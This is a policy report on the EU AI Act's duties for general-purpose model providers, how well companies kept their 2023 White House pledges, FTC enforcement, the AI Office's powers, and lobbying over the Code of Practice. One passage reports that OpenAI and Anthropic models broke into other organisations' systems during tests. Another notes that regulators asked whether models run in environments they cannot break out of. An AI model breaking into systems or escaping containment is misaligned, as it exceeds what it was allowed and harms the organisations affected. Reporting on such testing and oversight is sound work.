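The second duty, to publish a summary of the training content, came from the European Parliament, which voted for a narrower version before the White House pledges. That version covered only copyrighted material used to train generative models. The final Act keeps the Parliament's phrase "sufficiently detailed summary" but extends the duty to all training content and all general-purpose models.

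Trade secrets are a stronger objection to the public summary than to the technical documentation, because competitors can read the summary. The AI Office's template partly addresses this by using broad ranges for data size. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. Each is the template's highest range, so the summary doesn't show how far the real figures exceed these minimums.

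The summary still gives far more detail about the data than the system card does. OpenAI used material from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as well as private datasets, conversations from products such as ChatGPT, and synthetic data from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. It collected some data as late as 6 August 2026, four weeks before the release.

Other answers are vague. Asked whether it had licensed data commercially from rightsholders, OpenAI ticked "other" instead of "yes" or "no", and wrote that it enters into broad partnerships that may include access to non-public archives. The template asks for the most relevant domain names crawled, but OpenAI names only kinds of site, such as patent repositories and document-sharing services. The AI Office's template of July 2025 asked large providers to list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken from them. By that standard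 the answer looks inadequate, and a publisher cannot tell from it whether OpenAI used its site.

In its account of how it respects copyright, OpenAI says it uses the US Trade Representative's list of "notorious markets" as a signal to exclude pirate sites. The Code refers instead to sites that courts or public authorities in Europe have recognised as infringing, which the summary does not mention. The two lists may overlap, but a site that only a European court has found to be infringing could be missing from the US list.

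OpenAI says it crawled the web from roughly March 2013 to May 2026 and names only one crawler, GPTBot. The company was founded in December 2015, so either the oldest material came from someone else's collection or the date refers to something other than OpenAI's own crawling. Publishers could not block GPTBot by name until OpenAI announced it in August 2023. OpenAI also applies GPTBot opt-outs to public web datasets where it can, which may remove some older pages, but the summary does not include a count.

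## Compliance with the pledges and enforcement of the EU rules

By the end of 2024, the average pledging company had publicly documented about half of what it promised the White House, and nobody was responsible for checking the rest. Since August 2026, an EU regulator has had the power to check compliance and impose fines. But the regulator is small, and by early December 2026 it appeared to have issued only questions and warnings.

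### How the companies scored on the pledges

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen pledging companies on what they had made public. The researchers divided the pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text, and searched the companies' own publications up to 31 December 2024. A company got a point for each indicator, such as having a programme to detect insider threats, if its documents contained enough evidence of it. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest.

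The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 points, ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had joined only five months before the cut-off date. The table gives the average for each pledge.

| Pledge | Indicators | Average | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Adversarial testing | 3 | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic documented tests of every listed risk |
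| 2. Sharing information on risks | 4 | 53% | All sixteen belonged to a forum, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government |
| 3. Protecting model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% | Eleven companies scored zero |
| 4. Rewards for finding weaknesses | 2 | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| 5. Marking AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% | Fourteen companies got full marks, many because they made no such models |
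| 6. Public reports | 7 | 64% | All sixteen reported capabilities, but only five reported safety evaluations |
| 7. Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empowered their trust and safety teams |
| 8. AI for society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | No company got the point for helping citizens understand the technology |

Wang and colleagues give two averages for weight security, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results, and the revised version of September 2025 still contains both. The difference comes entirely from Palantir. The text lists it among the eleven companies that scored zero, which produces 17%, but the tables give it full marks, which produces 22.9%. The lower figure is probably right, because the researchers also write that no company got full marks and that only Anthropic disclosed an insider-risk programme. Correcting the tables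 would lower the overall average only slightly, to 52.7%.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. The seven companies that joined in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that joined in September averaged 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the pledges suited the first group's business better. If so, those companies' high scores may partly reflect things they would have done anyway.

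### What the scores cannot show

A score of zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence; it does not show that the company did nothing. Only the sixth pledge requires companies to publish anything. A company with excellent defences around its weights might keep them secret to avoid helping attackers, and would then score the same as a company with no defences. Wang and colleagues accept this but point out that at least one company had publicly met each weight-security indicator, so the others could probably disclose more with little risk.

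The method can also produce scores that are too high. It relies on what companies write about themselves and leaves out leaks and press reports. The researchers gave credit for a helpful step even if the company's other conduct worked against the same goal. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because of its work with two child-protection organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

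The total score depends on how the researchers divided up the pledges. Public reporting accounts for seven of the 30 points and the security of model weights for three, so a company that publishes a lot can score well overall with little evidence that it protects its weights. When each pledge counts equally, the average score falls from 53% to 49%.

A low score also does not necessarily mean that a company broke its pledges. The researchers assessed each company's flagship model, but the July 2023 pledges on testing and reporting apply only to models more powerful than the industry frontier. A company like Inflection may never have released such a model. The study also cannot show whether the pledges changed any company's behaviour, because it does not include evidence of what the companies would have done without them.

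An earlier check by *MIT Technology Review*, which Wang and colleagues summarise, found a similar pattern. A year after the pledges, the magazine asked the first seven companies what they had done, and six replied. It found more progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research than on information sharing, reporting of weaknesses by outsiders and public reports.

One of the four researchers, Rishi Bommasani, helped draft the Transparency chapter of the EU's Code. The team describes the study as "entirely unrelated" to that work. The connection matters more for the study's recommendations than for its scores, since the team published its evidence for every score. The team recommends that future commitments be precise, fit each company's role and be publicly verifiable. The Code is much more precise than the pledges and sets separate duties for providers of ordinary and systemic-risk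 models, but most of the evidence goes to the AI Office in confidence, so an outside team could repeat little of this study for the Code.

### Broken pledges under American law

The pledges themselves are unenforceable, as VentureBeat's *White House got AI firms to agree to voluntary safeguards* and many others said in 2023, because they give the government no right to penalise a company that fails to hire outside testers. But a company that tells the public it follows the pledges and then ignores them may be deceiving consumers, which is illegal under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act, enforced by the FTC. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) warned that the pledges could expose companies to enforcement under Section 5.

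*Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023), a legal commentary published four days after the announcement, makes the argument in more detail. Senior officials from each company affirmed the pledges at the White House, and some companies repeated them on their own websites. The FTC had already brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow Safe Harbor or Privacy Shield, two voluntary programmes for transferring Europeans' data to the United States. The FTC also considers a statement's overall impression on an ordinary consumer, so cautious wording such as "work toward" is not a complete defence. The states have almost identical powers.

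The comparison with Safe Harbor is limited because the pledges are vaguer. Companies in that programme certified that they followed a defined set of privacy principles, and a false claim to be certified was easy to prove. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* sets out the FTC's test for deception, which requires a material claim, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. A claim is material, roughly, if it could affect the consumer's choice.

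The promise of outside testing is probably the easiest to enforce. If a company advertised that independent experts test every major model and then released one that only its staff had tested, the claim would be specific and false, and it could matter to a parent choosing a chatbot for a child. The promise to protect model weights is also fairly specific, but few people choose a chatbot because its developer guards the weights well. A case over the general promise of "advancing privacy" would be very hard to win. In all three cases, the FTC would have to show what the company did, and a score of zero from Wang and colleagues would not be enough evidence.

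The sanctions are also weaker than in Europe. A first deception case usually ends in an order or a settlement that requires the company to change its conduct, and civil penalties generally follow only if the company breaks the order.

The FTC's current leadership favors applying this kind of existing law to AI. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, called comprehensive new regulation at such an early stage "foolish" (quoted in Inside Privacy, *FTC Challenges Deceptive Artificial Intelligence Claims*). On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on deception by AI companies. But according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the proposal is about companies that distort their models' answers to achieve undisclosed objectives, which has little to do with safety testing or the security of model weights.

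The International Center for Law & Economics examined what the major AI providers had told consumers and objected that the FTC may lack a legal basis even for this. A case over the pledges would partly avoid that objection, because the companies made them explicitly and in public. The larger obstacle may be political. Prem Trivedi of New America's Open Technology Institute, quoted in FedScoop, expected the Trump administration to put much less pressure on companies to be open about their training data and the risks of their models.

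### The Commission's powers

The EU duties applied for a year before anyone could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the AI Office, has had four main powers over providers of general-purpose models, which Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains:

- **Information (Article 91).** It can demand documents such as the technical documentation or a Model Report.
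- **Evaluation (Article 92).** If the documents are not enough, or the Scientific Panel warns of a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through an interface or to the source code.
- **Measures (Article 93).** It can require a provider to comply with its duties or reduce a risk. In the most serious cases it can have the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
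- **Fines (Article 101).** It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The two limits on fines, €15 million and 3% of turnover, are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, a fine of €15 million could take a large share of a small developer's income. Christoph estimates that 3% of the turnover of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion. The maximum percentages are higher under the Digital Services Act (6%) and the GDPR (4%). However, national authorities enforce the GDPR, and some of them have been slow, whereas the Commission fines model providers directly. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, adds that refusing an information request is punishable on its own and that the location of a company's headquarters makes no difference.

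Most disputes will probably end well before a fine. Suppose the AI Office doubts a company's claim that its new model cannot help attackers break into well-defended networks. It could first ask for the test results, then have its own experts repeat the tests. If the model did help those experts break in, the AI Office could open a "structured dialogue" with the company before ordering it to do anything. The company might offer to limit the model's hacking abilities to vetted customers. The Commission could then make that offer legally binding and close the case, much as it does in competition law.

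A recall is easiest to enforce if the model runs on the provider's own servers, because the provider can cut off access. A recall would be far less effective for a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

On 20 July 2026 the Commission adopted a procedural regulation on how it will evaluate models and obtain access to them, according to the law firm Sorainen's *European Legal Update* (2026). Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, describes a further Commission draft from October. It would give the AI Office five years to impose a fine, restart that period after any of six investigative steps, and cap the total at ten years.

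### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler writes that the requests' title, "Simple request for information", was misleading and that providers of systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler's firm represents model providers in the EU and had found the AI Office very cooperative until then.

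*Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), published by the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web, reports that the Commission confirmed on 1 September that more than 30 providers had received requests. Some concerned the safety of the most advanced models. Others concerned copyright and transparency, and went especially to providers that had stayed out of voluntary talks with the AI Office or had not published a summary of their training content. The Commission lists only 21 signatories of the Code, so some recipients must have been non-signatories.

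*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, described the requests in two speeches in October. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. The security questions included whether models run in environments that they cannot break out of.

Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients after their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such tests. But if a company refused to answer on that basis and the exemption turned out not to apply, the Commission could fine it for the refusal.

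The Commission has also issued public warnings. On 11 September its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told journalists that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission had announced no fines by early December, but this is only weak evidence that it is reluctant to use these powers. Christoph notes that under the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened proceedings against X within months, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year.

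### Staff, complaints and the 2026 amendments

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit has 36 people, about one for each company that received a request in August. A single Model Report for an advanced model can contain hundreds of test results. Other AI Office staff and outsiders can help. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) mentions a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and a Lead Scientific Adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford. But Christoph considers the AI Office significantly under-resourced and cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

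A small regulator depends heavily on what other people tell it. The AI Office has opened three channels:

- a complaint tool, which anyone can use to report providers of the AI systems that the AI Office supervises;
- a channel for downstream providers that believe the provider of their model has broken the rules;
- a whistleblower tool for people who work with providers of models or systems.

Of the AI Office's three complaint routes, only the whistleblower tool allows anonymous reports, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. People who use the other two must identify themselves so that the AI Office can judge whether they are entitled to complain. This could deter a small software firm whose product depends on the model it wants to report. The Commission promises confidentiality, but the provider might still guess the source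 if only a few customers knew about the problem.

The Commission describes its general complaint tool as covering AI systems and does not mention models. A newspaper that found a model's training summary inadequate might therefore have no formal way to complain, although it could still write to the AI Office.

The 2026 amendments to the Act mostly concerned rules other than those for general-purpose AI models. They postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. They also banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, starting in December 2026. The main change for general-purpose models was to the legal status of codes of practice. The core duties in Articles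 53 and 55 and the August 2026 enforcement date remained.

The amendments could still weaken the supervision of models indirectly. They made the AI Office responsible for AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines, and for systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. One office can now examine such a system and its model together, which should help when a danger comes from the combination. But staff who spend their time on consumer products have less time to evaluate models, and Christoph warned in May 2026 that the extra work would make the staff shortage worse.

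### Has EU law ended the pledges?

The companies intended the pledges to last until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" came into force. The clause does not specify whose regulations. If the AI Act counts, the pledges might have ended in August 2025, when its obligations for model providers began to apply, or perhaps a year later, when the Commission could enforce them. If only American rules count, the pledges may well still be in effect. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody undid the pledges when President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

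The best argument for counting EU law is that the clause does not specify a jurisdiction. Its apparent purpose was to fill a gap until binding rules arrived, and the Act binds most of the leading companies that made the pledges. A company that sells the same model in Paris and Chicago must test it under Article 55 before offering it in Paris, and customers in Chicago benefit too. The White House had also wanted international rules and consulted twenty governments on the pledges, so it was not thinking only of American law.

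The context supports the opposite reading, because the companies made their promises to the American government, which presented them as a stopgap for its own rules. In *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the White House wrote that it was working with companies "now" while it moved "urgently on regulatory action". Lawyers at the time seem to have read the clause this way. Morrison Foerster's *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines* treats the end of the pledges as a question for federal regulators, and mentions the draft AI Act only to show that Europe was further ahead.

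A pledging company that places no general-purpose model on the EU market has no duties under Articles 53 and 55 of the EU AI Act, so the Act has not replaced any of its promises. The same is true of a model released only in the United States.

Even if foreign law can count, the Act covers only some of the issues. It matches the pledges on testing and cybersecurity fairly well for systemic-risk models, but has no clear counterpart to the pledges to research societal risks and help address society's greatest challenges. A company could argue that "substantially" allows for a few gaps, or that each pledge ends separately once a law covers its subject. The second argument is attractive because it would be odd for a cybersecurity pledge to remain in force only because no law covers a pledge to fight climate change. But the clause refers to the commitments together and has no mechanism for ending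 them separately.

On balance, the American reading is more convincing. The EU reading is strongest for the promises on testing and weights, and only for models that the EU duties cover. American law could settle the matter more clearly. California's SB 53 overlaps with the pledges, but it is a state law and covers fewer subjects. A federal bill is still only a proposal. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that two senators introduced it on 24 September 2026, and that it would create a permanent AI Safety Board and penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day.

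The expiry clause records only what the companies "intend", so a company could also announce that it no longer follows the pledges. Until it does, the clause may be a poor defence in a deception case. At the time of Wang and colleagues' study, Anthropic had a web page that listed its voluntary commitments and what it had done about each. A consumer who reads such a page would reasonably assume that the promises still apply, even if EU rules have come into force.

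## Who shaped the EU text: lawmakers, developers and outside experts

The companies that made the White House pledges also lobbied directly over the EU rules, sometimes against legal requirements to do what they had pledged. In July 2023 Google and Microsoft pledged to have outsiders test their models, and in early 2025 both argued that the EU's code of practice should not make outside assessment compulsory. But developers were only one influence. The idea of a code probably came from three European governments, and independent experts wrote it, most of them from institutions outside the EU.

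### OpenAI's lobbying before the pledges

OpenAI was lobbying EU officials a year before it made the pledges. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, used documents that *TIME* magazine had obtained from the European Commission through freedom-of-information requests. Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022, worried that the AI Act would class general-purpose systems as "high-risk", a category with strict rules. In September 2022, two months before it launched ChatGPT, OpenAI followed up with a seven-page white paper for the Commission and the member states. The company argued that

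- general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 are not high-risk in themselves;
- lawmakers should drop an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if its text or images could pass for human work;
- developers should be able to update a system quickly for safety reasons without waiting for a new official assessment;
- minor uses in hiring and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions, should be exempt.

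The European Parliament's June 2023 position left out the amendment and did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. Lawmakers had also added an exemption for systems that only assist human decisions. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights, who reviewed the white paper for *TIME*.

The documents do not show that OpenAI's requests caused the changes, although the timing is consistent with that. Google and Microsoft had made similar requests, and the success of ChatGPT made lawmakers completely rethink the rules for general-purpose AI. OpenAI did not escape regulation, because Parliament gave "foundation models" their own duties. OpenAI told *TIME* that it had supported making these models a separate category.

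In the white paper OpenAI also described its safety measures, such as telling users they were dealing with an AI and developing tools to recognise AI-generated images. It seemed to offer these as a reason for lighter rules. Ten months later it promised the White House similar work on marking AI-generated content. Daniel Leufer of the digital-rights group Access Now complained that OpenAI boasted about its safety work but objected as soon as anyone proposed making it "a regulatory floor". A company could reply that it can change its practice at any time, whereas a legal duty is slow to change and carries fines. Developers made a version of this argument again when they lobbied over the Code.

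### The deadlock of autumn 2023

After June 2023, Parliament, the member states and the Commission negotiated the final text of the Act in private. By October they were moving towards two tiers of rules, with basic duties for all foundation models and heavier ones for the most capable, including regular adversarial testing by outsiders. In November France, Germany and Italy rejected this in a joint paper, opposing "un-tested norms" for foundation models and proposing "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no sanctions at first. Under their proposal, developers would also have had to write model cards, short documents that describe a model and its limits.

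Neither Parliament nor the member states had previously proposed codes of practice for models. Negotiators added them during these final talks, so the three governments' paper is the most likely source. European governments had therefore asked for a voluntary code, although it may look like an American import because most of its signatories are large American companies. The pledges may still have contributed indirectly, since the three governments suggested that the codes could follow the principles of the G7's Hiroshima Process, and the G7's text shares many phrases with the pledges.

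France and Germany had their own AI developers to protect. Mistral AI, founded in Paris in 2023, had Cédric O, a former French digital minister, as an adviser. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that the EU should regulate the uses of AI and not the underlying models. The German developer Aleph Alpha took a similar position.

The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory puts more blame on the largest technology companies. Its *Byte by byte* (2023), which draws on internal documents and lobbying data, concludes that these companies had "disproportionate, often top-level, access" to officials in 2023 and had largely prevented much-needed rules for foundation models. Its *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023) adds that opposition from member states had severely derailed the negotiations.

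American and European lobbying overlapped. Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), Microsoft's entry in the German parliament's lobbying register, describes the company's work on the Act at national level in Germany, particularly during the final negotiations. Among other things, Microsoft sought "sensible" requirements for providers of foundation models. It also invested in Mistral in February 2024, two months after the political agreement. The published record does not show how much of the French or German position came from any one company and how much came from the governments' own industrial policy.

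The Commission proposed a compromise combining two tiers with codes of practice, and negotiators agreed on a version of it in December 2023. The three governments got the codes they wanted but failed to block the second tier and its binding duties. Corporate Europe Observatory had published both of its studies in November, before the agreement, so its conclusion that companies had largely prevented the rules was premature.

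Corporate Europe Observatory revised its account in *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation with the German organisation LobbyControl. It argued that negotiators had severely weakened the binding duties during a 36-hour session in December and left important safeguards to a voluntary code. This is partly right, because Parliament had wanted every foundation model provider to assess its model's risks, and the Act requires this only for systemic-risk models. But negotiators also added duties that Parliament had not voted for, including reporting serious incidents.

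### Who drafted the Code

The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups to write the Code. They worked unpaid and did not need the participants to agree with the result. Almost 1,000 people attended the first plenary meeting on 30 September 2024. The drafters had to finish by 2 May 2025 but missed the deadline by more than two months.

| Version | Date | What changed |
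|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 36 pages, with many details still open |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 66 pages; added performance indicators for each commitment |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | Dropped discrimination from the mandatory risks; softened several copyright measures |
| Final version | 10 July 2025 | Three separate chapters; limited the duty to publish summaries |

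The schedule favoured organisations with large policy teams. In *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs asked for written comments by 28 November, two weeks after publication. A large developer could assign a different specialist to each working group, while many campaign groups had one or two people for the whole process.

### What companies asked for and what they got

Several companies' requests are public in the German register. Microsoft sent its papers on the second and third drafts to the German economics ministry on 10 February and 8 April 2025. Google's German branch submitted a summary of its objections to the second draft (Lobbyregister, 2025). The register also contains a confidential *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, in which a group of model providers addressed the chairs directly. The Microsoft papers show what the company wanted from the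 German government, which had a seat on the board of member states that assessed the Code, but they do not prove that the chairs read the same text.

The table compares four provisions with these requests.

| Provision | Earlier draft | Companies' request | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright checks on data from third parties | Second draft: "copyright due diligence" | Remove | No such measure |
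| Outside assessment | First draft: "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" | Make it optional | Mandatory, with two exemptions |
| Near misses | Third draft: track, document and report | Remove | Include only if they seem connected to a serious incident |
| Public summaries | Third draft: expected for each model | Cut back | Only "if and insofar as necessary" |

Companies got most of what they wanted on copyright checks, near misses and public summaries, but they did not get their main demand on outside assessment.

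**Copyright.** The second draft required developers to check whether datasets they obtained from others infringed copyright. The joint paper's signatories objected that the makers of public datasets often provide little information, and that there may be nobody to ask. They also argued that the measure would "reverse the burden of proof", since developers would have to show that they had complied before anyone accused them. Microsoft made the same argument in its February paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, and asked the drafters to delete the measure. The third draft required only "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about such datasets, and the final version omitted the subject.

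Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council, by contrast, complained to Corporate Europe Observatory that developers had used authors' works without asking, and that the burden of proving it now fell on authors. Authors usually cannot see what is in a training dataset, so developers are better placed to check. This is a good argument for requiring developers to do some checking, though a small developer that uses a public archive of billions of pages could not examine every page.

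Companies did not get everything they wanted on copyright. The joint paper's signatories questioned the need for a contact point for complaints, but the final Code requires one. In April, Microsoft wanted developers to be bound only by training opt-outs that website owners express through robots.txt or future standards, but the Code also covers some other machine-readable signals.

**Outside assessment.** The joint paper's signatories wanted the Code to encourage outside assessment, not require it, and only for a company that lacked the necessary expertise and could not show that its model added no risk beyond those of models already on the market. They also wanted to limit outside assessors to querying the model through an interface, with no access to its internal workings and no right to publish results. They called the wider access in the Code's second draft "a red line".

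Microsoft gave further reasons in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*: Recital 114 of the Act allows internal or external testing, qualified assessors are scarce, and there are no established standards for judging them. Google argued in its *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* that mandatory third-party assessment could expose intellectual property and cause bottlenecks. Both companies were resisting a legal duty close to their 2023 White House pledge, though not necessarily breaking the pledge itself, which lets a company choose which outsiders to hire and what they examine.

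Lobbyregister's *Änderungen des Verhaltenskodex für KI-Modelle* (2025) records that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, also lobbied for the Code to require testing by qualified, independent third parties. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, criticised the Code's third draft for weakening many safeguards but welcomed changes that made it harder for companies to exempt themselves from outside assessment.

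The final Code keeps assessment mandatory, with exemptions for similarly safe models and for a lack of qualified evaluators. Both cover situations that Microsoft had raised in April. The joint paper on the second draft already discusses a condition like the first exemption, so the comparison with existing models was not a late concession to Microsoft. The drafters also partly crossed the companies' "red line" by allowing evaluators access to a model's internal workings where appropriate and by allowing independent researchers who study a model after release to publish their findings.

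**Near misses and other reports.** In April Microsoft objected to reporting near misses because the Act covers only confirmed incidents. It also wanted to drop a requirement for companies to submit an assessment of each new model four weeks after notifying the Commission, often before training was complete. The final Code requires neither, although a company must still confirm its Framework by that deadline. The joint paper's signatories had asked for reviews of how well companies follow their Frameworks to take place once a year instead of every six months. The final Code requires them every 12 months, or sooner if a problem arises.

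These matches are close, but the drafters may have had their own reasons for the changes. Lawmakers had removed near misses from the Act's definition of a serious incident, so Microsoft's legal point was sound, and the drafters could have noticed it themselves. The chairs also wrote in *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that they had concentrated on streamlining and simplifying the text and planned to use feedback to improve it further. Removing overlapping reports is an obvious way to simplify a long code.

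**Public summaries.** Google called the public transparency requirements in the second draft excessive and a security risk, and the joint paper's signatories argued that parts of them went beyond the Act. The drafters nevertheless kept the broader duty in the third draft and cut it back only in the final version. That late change became one of MEPs' main complaints.

### Two risks and one argument

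The drafters had moved large-scale discrimination to the optional risks in the third draft. Corporate Europe Observatory found that Google and Microsoft had asked for this in identical wording, and took that as a sign that the two competitors had coordinated. They probably had, and the joint paper shows that providers were openly working together on the second draft. But its signatories also mention that the chairs had asked in their own feedback form whether to remove discrimination, so the drafters already had doubts, which the companies encouraged.

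The AI Office may also have contributed to this. It added a box to the second draft pointing out that the Act itself defines systemic risk and that Commission guidelines might be a better place to discuss the definition. A narrow reading of the Act could therefore have come from officials or the experts as well as from industry.

In its April 2025 paper, Microsoft asked the drafters to make harmful manipulation optional, for almost the same reasons the joint paper had given for discrimination. Microsoft argued that manipulation was not specific to a model's high-impact capabilities, depended heavily on how a firm used the model, and was hard to measure in the model itself. This time the drafters refused and kept manipulation on the mandatory list. If corporate pressure had been enough to remove a risk, both risks would probably have come off the list. The drafters seem to have found the argument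 convincing for discrimination but not for manipulation, although the two requests came at different stages and Microsoft may have cared more about discrimination.

### Privileged access

Model providers had more contact with the drafters than anyone else. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the AI Office invited providers to separate workshops with the chairs, and 15 American companies made up nearly half of the reported guest list, which also included Mistral and the Finnish developer Silo AI. The other participants mostly met the chairs in large online meetings, where they submitted questions in advance, voted for the ones they wanted answered and could respond to speakers only with emojis. Civil-society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft, and one participant recalled being told there that only minor changes were still possible.

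Google, by contrast, complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers. Both complaints can be true, since developers were a small minority of the participants but had the best access.

The Act provides a legal basis for treating providers differently from other participants. Article 56(3) allows the AI Office to invite providers to "participate" in drawing up a code, while civil society, academics and others may "support the process". Providers also know their models best and are the only companies that can sign the code. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain described the arrangement as a possible compromise, because the Act did not require the AI Office to include civil society at all. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources reported that participants never received the promised minutes of the provider workshops, which these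 reasons do not explain.

The AI Office had also hired outside contractors to support the drafting. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl were complaining to the European Ombudsman about the contractors' conflicts of interest. The lead firm, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award while it was supporting the drafting. The second contractor, Intellera, was owned by Accenture, which works with several American model providers. The third was CEPS, a think tank whose corporate members included Google, Meta and Microsoft.

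The contractors organised meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. A biased summary could have tilted the text without anyone noticing, but the campaign groups did not publish an example of one, and there is no evidence on record that the contractors affected the text. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management consulted by the campaign groups, said that business ties are not automatically a conflict of interest, though they could be a political problem.

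The most serious allegations concern the last weeks before the code was published. On 30 June 2025, ten days before publication, Nemitz and Oueslati wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access. In *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Andrews reports a similar protest from five MEPs, including Brando Benifei and Axel Voss. They accused the Commission of allowing last-minute changes that removed elements of public transparency and weakened the rules on assessing and reducing risks. They asked how this respected due process when Parliament "was not consulted" on the changes but most providers had reportedly seen the full text.

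Parliament had taken part in the earlier rounds of consultation, so the complaint was specifically about the final changes. Some of the same politicians had already objected to the third draft. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), they told Commissioner Henna Virkkunen that narrowing a law through a code of practice was "dangerous" and "undemocratic".

The evidence that companies influenced the rules on public summaries is fairly good. Companies had asked for weaker rules, the drafters weakened them late in the process, and providers reportedly saw the text when Parliament did not. But no published document shows a provider requesting that particular change in those weeks, or a drafter agreeing to it. Benifei said that model providers had obtained "important concessions", but also that MEPs had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright.

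### Objections and refusals to sign

Industry groups thought the drafters had conceded too little. In December 2024 CCIA Europe (2024), a trade association for large technology companies, called the second draft worse than the first in critical areas and warned that it would endanger trade secrets. When the final version appeared, Boniface de Champris of CCIA Europe acknowledged that the drafters had streamlined the safety measures. He still considered the Code too prescriptive and broader than the Act, and thought the provisions on copyright complaints and opt-outs had got worse.

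European companies had similar concerns. Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden* reports that twelve associations from Europe's digital sector called the third draft of the Code "encouraging" but "still insufficient" and found its reporting obligations too heavy. In early July 2025, Mistral's chief executive joined the heads of Airbus, ASML and other large European companies in asking for a two-year pause in applying the Act's main duties. Mistral signed the Code soon afterwards.

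In a confidential paper on the second draft of the Code, Meta called the text "regulatory overreach", and its chief lobbyist warned that the company would not sign without significant changes. On 18 July 2025 Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, announced that Meta would not sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The objection about scope has some force where the Code requires outside assessment, since the Act leaves companies a choice. It is a weaker reason to reject the whole Code, because Meta must still prove that it complies with the Act and will have less guidance on how to do so.

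Google had made many of the same objections but signed. It said the final version came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals, but remained concerned that the Act and the Code would slow the development and use of AI in Europe (Brussels Signal, *Unlike Meta, Google signs EU AI Code of Practice*, 2025). The software association BSA (2025), which represents companies such as Microsoft and Adobe, welcomed the Code's better protection of trade secrets and closer fit with the Act.

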